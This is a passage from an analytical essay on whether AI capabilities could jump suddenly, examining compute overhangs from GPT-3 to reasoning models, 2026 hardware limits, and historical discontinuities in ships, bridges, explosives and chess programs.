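Gwern concludes that GPT-3 "just required more compute & data than anyone was willing to risk". Its basic design dated from early 2018, and he thinks even the older kind of language model would probably have worked, but cost more. On his account, the richer laboratories had the money, staff and chips but didn't believe in scale. DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, with the brain as a guide, and the Google Brain team preferred work that would soon be useful in products. OpenAI had less money and couldn't have beaten DeepMind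 at its own method, so it risked less by relying on size.

Even the finished GPT-3 didn't persuade everyone at once. Five months after OpenAI announced it, nobody else had trained a model of the same general type with more than Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters. DeepMind announced a larger model, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, only in December 2021, and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM followed in April 2022.

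The laboratories that waited can be partly excused. The $5 million covers only the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that such runs made up about 10% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. If the share was similar in 2020, a rival would have needed roughly $50 million, including the failed experiments. The payoff was also hard to foresee. Gwern knows of nobody who predicted in numbers what a model of that size could do, and OpenAI had no mass-market product until ChatGPT in late 2022.

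I think richer companies missed the opportunity to build GPT-3 for about two years, or three counting from the invention of the transformer in 2017. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that one group can spend ten times as much as anyone else on the right approach, and Ngo's doubt that developers find every simple improvement. It also fits Christiano's expectation that such missed opportunities are more common when the sums are small, since a $5 million opportunity is much easier to overlook than a $500 million one.

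GPT-3's training run used twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero's had about two and a half years earlier. Growth of 4.5 times a year would have brought an increase of more than 40 times over that period, so GPT-3 was not a leap in total training compute either, although AlphaGo Zero had been unusually large for its time. OpenAI mainly applied a familiar amount of compute to a use that others had neglected.

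### Reasoning models as a sudden opening

Reasoning models are a closer test of what happens when a new method makes existing hardware more useful. When OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning became new ways to improve answers by using more compute, and developers had barely begun to scale up either one.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* collects the evidence on how little the first ones cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about $1 million, or 6 × 10²³ FLOP, on the reinforcement learning for R1, a model with scores similar to o1's. This was about 20% of the cost of the ordinary training that came before it. The equivalent stage for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took less than 1% of the compute of its base model, and for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 0.01%. (Those two are weaker evidence, because they had first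 learned from reasoning that other models wrote out.)

The largest training runs at the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A leading developer could therefore have given the new method over 150 times as much compute as DeepSeek did without setting a record for total training compute. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this stage was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise their spending on it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

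This time, developers did not need persuading to scale up reasoning training. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, whereas nobody had come near GPT-3 five months after OpenAI announced it. Within months of o1, OpenAI announced o3, which had ten times as much reasoning training. Epoch AI calculated that if reasoning training kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with total training compute within about a year. It could then grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. xAI's reasoning training may have reached that point even sooner, with Grok 4 in July 2025.

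Developers couldn't use all that hardware on the first day because reinforcement learning also requires difficult problems with checkable answers, and the supply of good ones is limited. Engineers have to find out by experiment which problems and rewards work.

The effect looked like a jump on some tests but not others. Epoch AI found that ordinary models were improving fairly slowly on practice questions for the AIME mathematics contest, and that reasoning models scored far above that trend. On GeoBench, which tests how well models can guess where a photograph was taken, reasoning models stayed close to the earlier trend.

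If o1's lead over GPT-4o matched the gain from a tenfold increase in ordinary training, it was equal to roughly one year of growth in effective compute. GPT-4o had first appeared about half a year earlier, so the discontinuity was about six months, far short of the ten years that would make it substantial.

Broader measures show a change of pace. The length of task that AI systems can complete in METR's tests has been doubling more than twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019. Two years at the faster rate would put systems nearly three years ahead of where the slower rate would have taken them. That lead would build up over several generations of models, and it may not all come from reasoning training. Epoch AI's capabilities index, by contrast, has risen at a fairly steady rate since September 2024.

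A new method therefore opened up gains that hardware could bring quickly, which is the exception AI Impacts allows for. Developers took about a year to achieve most of those gains, so progress sped up but came in many steps. A method that needed fewer experiments and less specialised data might have produced one large step instead.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before reasoning models, developers used nearly all their training compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Post-training is everything after that, including reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, came mostly from pre-training. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company was aiming for another tenfold jump and had to train across several clusters because no single cluster had enough chips.

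GPT-4.5's extra compute did bring the expected improvement. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated a trend from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, and found that GPT-4.5 was on or above that trend. But the model seems to have disappointed OpenAI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

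GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and was probably the first numbered GPT model to take less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this with an illustrative budget of $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. With new post-training techniques, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pre-training, but would cost an extra $4 million instead of an extra $400 million. The new techniques could get the same overall performance with only $20 million of pre-training.

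OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. But experiments on a large model take longer and cost more, and good data for post-training was scarce. Anthropic was also winning customers with its coding models, so OpenAI risked losing business by waiting. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model in the time it had.

This roughly fits the economic reply, that a company with two ways to use hardware should put the next dollar where it adds most, even if the other way still works well. OpenAI also used the chips that it didn't put into a giant training run. Its spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, much of it for experiments.

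But the episode also shows that a developer can know about a gain and still be unable to get it quickly. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. That left room for a model that combined much more pre-training with the new post-training. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to combine the two in GPT-6, and thought that growth in training compute could return strongly because companies had kept building data centres. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the forecast is hard to check because companies seldom publish training compute figures.

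### What limits hardware in 2026

The largest technology companies are spending so heavily that they show little sign of neglecting hardware. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) put their planned capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion and reported that even this wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that these companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year, and projects that spending on AI chips and data centres by all companies will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Some of that money goes on buildings, power contracts and existing systems, or on capacity that will open later.

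Prices also suggest that useful chips are scarce. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% in 2026. If companies had many idle chips, they would profit by renting them out, and prices would fall.

xAI did exactly that. It agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. That would add about a quarter to what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Existing hardware can therefore change hands quickly, but the buyer has to pay more than the hardware is worth to whoever has it.

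Individual developers' computing resources have grown fastest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, about 17 times as much. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

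The growth of individual training runs is less certain. Epoch AI puts it at about five times a year since 2020 for leading language models, with a likely range of four to six. But most of the recent figures are informal estimates, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the range for 2022 to 2024 alone is 1.5 to 11.8 times a year.

Developers also need enough memory and electricity to keep their processors busy. The total speed at which the world's AI chips can move data in and out of memory has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If that growth fell behind, processors would spend more time idle. OpenAI's data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, and the company expects to need more than ten gigawatts in 2027. Money may be less of an obstacle for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI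 compute?* (2026), using Anthropic as a test case, found that finance is unlikely to be the first thing to hold back growth.

Developers have also increased training compute by training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. This can't continue for much longer, because instead of training for more than about nine months, a developer would probably do better to start later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027.

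Genewein and colleagues think the pace of AI development might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade. Epoch AI sees a limit approaching at about the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20%, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share will reach about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep growing at the same rate only if worldwide spending on AI hardware more than doubled every year, starting from about $1 trillion.

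### How much larger a training run could be

Final training runs use a small share of a developer's hardware. Denain and Wu estimate that they made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax, all with wide margins of error. Research used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and serving customers used the rest. If the 2024 share still applied, final runs used about 5% of OpenAI's total compute that year.

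The 5% is an average over the year and covers several models, while a big training run occupies many chips for a few months, so it doesn't follow that OpenAI could suddenly train a model 20 times as large. Developers also need experiments to learn what is worth training, so the hardware used for them isn't really spare.

A better method is to ask how much training various groups of chips could do in three months:

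| Hardware at the end of 2025 | Compute in three months | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The largest single data centre | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.4 times |
| Everything OpenAI used | 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 9 times |
| All AI chips operating in the world | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 80 times |

The first row uses Jaeho Lee's calculation of what the largest site could do in a month, from *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025). The other rows assume that chips run at a third of their top speed, which is typical of large training runs, and that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide. None of the rows allows for time lost when chips in different places exchange data.

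OpenAI could reach nine times Grok 4's compute only by closing ChatGPT and stopping all other research. It could reach four or five times with half its hardware, but giving up that much would still be a serious sacrifice. Transformer notes that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, twice Grok 4's total, to continue the trend of earlier GPT models. Under the table's assumptions, a run of that size would have taken all the hardware OpenAI had at the end of 2024, equivalent to about 386,000 H100s, for three months.

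OpenAI's hardware has grown since then. If it kept quadrupling each year, all of it together could have supplied about 25 times Grok 4's compute by October 2026. The newest training runs have probably grown too, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. My best guess is that a leading developer could quickly give a single run 3 to 10 times as much compute as its largest so far. The figure could be below 2 if recent unpublished runs were very large, or above 20 if there haven't been any and the developer were willing to stop serving its customers. The jump formula, with Greenblatt's 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, gives a gain of 0.6 to 1.2 standard deviations for my 3-to-10 range, or less than a year of recent progress.

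A government could assemble more computing power by pooling existing hardware. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In principle, the government would therefore need the cooperation of only a few owners. But most of these chips are already in use for paid work, and they are spread over many sites.

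These estimates apply to methods that developers already use at full scale. A new method that has run only at small scale could have hundreds or thousands of times as much spare hardware available as it has used, as reasoning training did in late 2024. The industry took about a year to use most of that spare hardware. It now has several times as many chips, so developers could scale up the next such method faster if they don't have to wait for data or experiments.

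## Sudden jumps in size in other technologies and in chess programs

Large companies have invested heavily in AI for little more than a decade, which is a short record for judging how often people could build something much bigger but don't, and then do so in one step. Ships, bridges and explosives have much longer records, and researchers can use chess programs to separate the effects of hardware and software.

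### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 measures of technological progress. It found candidates through its own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions, and Discover reported that AI Impacts would pay $50 to $500 for a strong example. For each candidate, it chose a measure, such as the weight of the largest ship, and calculated how far ahead of trend each new record was.

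In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counts ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. Twelve of the 38 measures had at least one such jump. On average, a measure had one about every thousand years, and these jumps accounted for about 14% of its total progress.

Those rates are probably too high for technology as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose cases that looked abrupt. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes their request for outside help, which mentions a list of technologies that others had already called discontinuous. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The researchers also used their own judgment to decide which jumps clearly departed from trend, and they counted only 14 of the 39 century-sized jumps. Grace expects some errors, but would be surprised if the list of ten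 events gained or lost more than three.

Jumps were most common in features that are useful but not the main point of a product, such as a ship's size. The 16 measures of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Three measures of overall value, including the price of books and the cost-effectiveness of explosives, had none. This is what the economic reply predicts, but three measures is very few, and value is hard to measure, so the researchers may have missed a jump.

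### Objects far larger than any before

Three of the ten events came from building something much larger than its predecessors: a ship, a bridge and a pyramid.

The steamship *Great Eastern*, which the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, putting it roughly 400 years ahead of the trend. As far as Grace can tell, it was built because Brunel thought it was a good idea. Weak demand seems to have limited ship size more than engineering did. Brunel intended the ship for voyages to the Far East, but too few people wanted to make them. Its owners ran it across the Atlantic instead, never filled its holds, and sold it in 1864 after years of losses. When a rock tore an 83-foot gash in its hull, no dry dock in the United States was large enough to repair it.

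The new owners used the ship to lay telegraph cables, so its size had some value. But about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. Shipbuilders before Brunel could have built bigger ships, but they would have gained little from doing so.

The 400-year figure also depends on how one extends the earlier trend. AI Impacts had no complete record of the largest ships, so it used British warships, whose size had been growing faster and faster. If that acceleration had continued, the *Great Eastern* would have been only 11 to 13 years early.

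The George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931 between New York City and New Jersey, was a much better investment. Its main span was nearly twice as long as the previous record. Most long suspension bridges had stiff supporting frames along the deck, and their spans were about 60 times as long as the deck was thick. Othmar Ammann, who designed the bridge, left out the frames and used a ratio of about 350. He relied on a theory, not yet confirmed, that the weight of a longer deck would help keep it steady. Grace isn't sure that this explains the record length, and notes that the crossing was also unusually valuable. By 2016 the bridge was the world's busiest for motor vehicles.

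This case comes closest to the exception AI Impacts allows for, in which a new idea suddenly makes a larger size worthwhile. But the span less than doubled, and that counts as more than a century of progress only because bridge spans had been growing slowly. Compute for the largest AI training runs grows fivefold a year, so a doubling would put a developer only about five months ahead.

The Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, was 62.5 metres tall, while the tallest earlier structure on record was about 13 metres. Within roughly a century, the Egyptians raised the record to 146.5 metres. It is unclear what limited earlier builders, though few rulers could have directed so much labour. The pyramid was a royal tomb, so there is no good way to compare its value with its cost.

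Germany's Paris Gun, from the First World War, is a similar case to the *Great Eastern*. It fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the earlier record was around one mile. But the shells carried little explosive, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The Germans mainly wanted to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that engineers could have built such a gun earlier but had no good reason to.

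The transatlantic telegraph is a better example of a valuable opportunity that people left unused. In 1858, the first working cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, while the fastest ships took more than a week. The cable failed after about a month. Everyone knew what a cable could do, but replacing it took eight years, mostly because investors had lost confidence and were slow to fund another. They had some reason for doubt, since most attempts to lay a cable failed.

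Other jumps came from gradual improvements that reached a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. The first to cross non-stop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Grace points out that long-range missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, and that someone watching the progress of rockets could have predicted it. Someone could likewise predict a jump in AI by watching a method that is behind the leading systems but improving faster.

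### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The nuclear weapons of 1945 were roughly 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But Grace puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, which helps explain why explosive force per dollar didn't clearly improve.

Grace lists four features that might explain the jump. Nuclear weapons used a new source of energy, and governments spent much more on them than on earlier explosives research. Such weapons also seem to have been worth a huge investment before scientists understood that they were possible. Finally, a nuclear explosion requires a critical mass of material, so a bomb with too little uranium produces no nuclear explosion rather than a smaller one.

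Building a larger version of an existing design, as with the *Great Eastern*, can't explain the jump in explosive power that came with the first atomic bombs, and physics may not explain all of it either. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that people overlook how much of the work went into producing enough uranium and plutonium. A critic in the discussion replied that the essay's measures and time periods were chosen to make history look smoother. Both points have some merit. Producing the material helps to explain why the project took years and billions of dollars, while the physics explains why the first bombs were so much more powerful than anything before them.

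A late gain in understanding is the worrying feature for AI, because Ngo suspects that a discovery causes a bigger jump when compute is already plentiful. But language models have no known equivalent of a critical mass, and their loss falls smoothly as compute grows.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess programs provide a direct test of how much more performance existing machines can deliver with better software. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) took Stockfish 8, a leading chess program released in 2016, and estimated how well it would have played on older computers. He ran about 10,000 matches against slower versions of the same program and against older programs, limiting how many positions each could examine. He then worked out which year's computers could have examined that many positions in a tournament game.

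Stockfish 8 had an Elo rating of about 3400 on 2019 hardware. On an ordinary home computer from 1994, it would still have reached about 2850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, needed 30 connected processors and 480 special chess chips.

The estimate overstates what the old machine could do, because Hippke gave the program one gigabyte of memory, which almost no such computer had. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, he repeated the experiment with better speed measurements and moved the date to 1997. Home computers running the software of their own time reached Kasparov's level only around 2006, hence the estimate of a ten-year hardware overhang.

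The second experiment also measured the returns to hardware. Each row below gives Stockfish 8 sixteen times as many positions to examine as the row above:

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Gain from 16 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1903 | – |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 899 |
| 1.09 million | 3205 | 403 |
| 17.5 million | 3302 | 97 |

In chess programs, more hardware brings enormous gains at first and then very little. Someone who had seen only the gain from the first hardware increase would badly overestimate the gain from the third. Part of the flattening may come from the way programmers tuned Stockfish, since another program, Houdini 3, kept gaining strongly until it examined several million positions per move. In chess, as in Hex, there is also a limit because no program can do better than perfect play. Scientific research may have no comparable limit, so gains there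 might flatten much later, or not at all.

No sudden jump occurred despite the ten-year overhang. Programmers improved their software gradually, and the best ratings rose with it. Somebody in 1997 would have needed the software of 2016 to release the whole overhang at once. Even that would have produced a jump of only about ten years, just enough for AI Impacts to call it substantial. Any improvement in algorithms creates an overhang in retrospect, because the better algorithm would have worked on older machines too.

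Hippke suggests that future algorithms could likewise get 100 to 1,000 times as much out of today's hardware. If that improvement arrived all at once, the gain would be 2.4 to 3.6 SDs at Greenblatt's rate for AI models. But chess alone is a weak basis for forecasting AI in general. Hippke also found that a chess program based on a neural network, as the leading AI systems are, ran worse on old machines than Stockfish 8 did.

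### Old chess programs on modern computers

Running new software on old machines only partly answers the question. As *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* explains, programmers design each program for the computers of its time, so testing old software on new machines is also useful.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) gave Rebel 6, a strong chess program from the 1990s, about 200 times its original compute and had it play 1,911 games against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 games and lost the rest. From these results, he estimated that the extra compute had raised Rebel's rating by 274 points, from 2415 to 2689. The total gap between Rebel on its original computer and Stockfish 13 on a modern one was 1,215 points, so hardware alone explained less than a quarter of it.

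Over shorter periods, hardware mattered more. Between 2013 and 2021, good home computers became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish, enough to close half of the gap between its 2013 and 2021 versions. The difference fits the table above, where each further multiplication of hardware adds less.

These tests can also help show whether better software makes extra hardware more valuable, which the case for a sudden opening depends on. Stockfish 8 gained between 325 and 500 points from an increase in compute similar to Rebel's. But it was playing against copies of itself, which exaggerates differences in strength. In Hippke's comparison of the 2013 and 2021 versions, matches within the Stockfish family inflated the gap by about two-thirds. A similar correction would reduce Stockfish 8's gain to between 200 and 300 points, about the same as Rebel's. On this rough evidence, the newer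 program was much stronger at every speed but didn't clearly gain more from added hardware.

Chess programmers did take hardware seriously. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examined chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. It found that designers had paid to increase their computing power faster than chips were improving, and that this had made their systems more capable. That supports the economic reply in fields where people already knew that more computing power would help.

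### The 2007 jump in chess ratings

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rates chess programs by having them play each other on standard computers. Its ratings contain one conspicuous jump. AI Impacts dates the jump to 2007 in its page on AGI and says it was equivalent to a little over five years of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* dates it to 2008 and gives its size as four years of progress. The later date fits better with ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists*, which reports that a new program, Deep Rybka 3, topped the September 2008 list with a rating of 3238.

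The SSDF had begun using a much faster test computer at the same time, and both the computer and the new version of Rybka seem to have contributed. Two other rating lists also showed large jumps when the new Rybka appeared, even though their hardware hadn't changed. The SSDF's jump was roughly 120 points larger, which is about the average gain for all programs on its list, so the faster computer probably accounts for the difference.

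From 1984 to 2008, the top SSDF rating rose by about 67 points a year, so 120 points equals nearly two years of progress. That leaves two or three years of progress for Rybka itself. Hippke disagrees, and wrote in the discussion of *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* that the jump was specific to the SSDF list. The case for a real improvement in software seems stronger, because it draws on two named lists, while Hippke gave no figures.

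A later SSDF test confirms that a new computer alone can raise a program's rating. In *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022), the program Booot 6.5 is rated 73 points higher on the association's newer machine than on the one introduced in 2008.

The hardware part of the 2008 jump came from the way the SSDF ran its tests. As late as 2005, it was still using a 1,200-megahertz processor, although chess players could already buy faster ones. Several years of gradual improvement in home computers then showed up in the ratings all at once.
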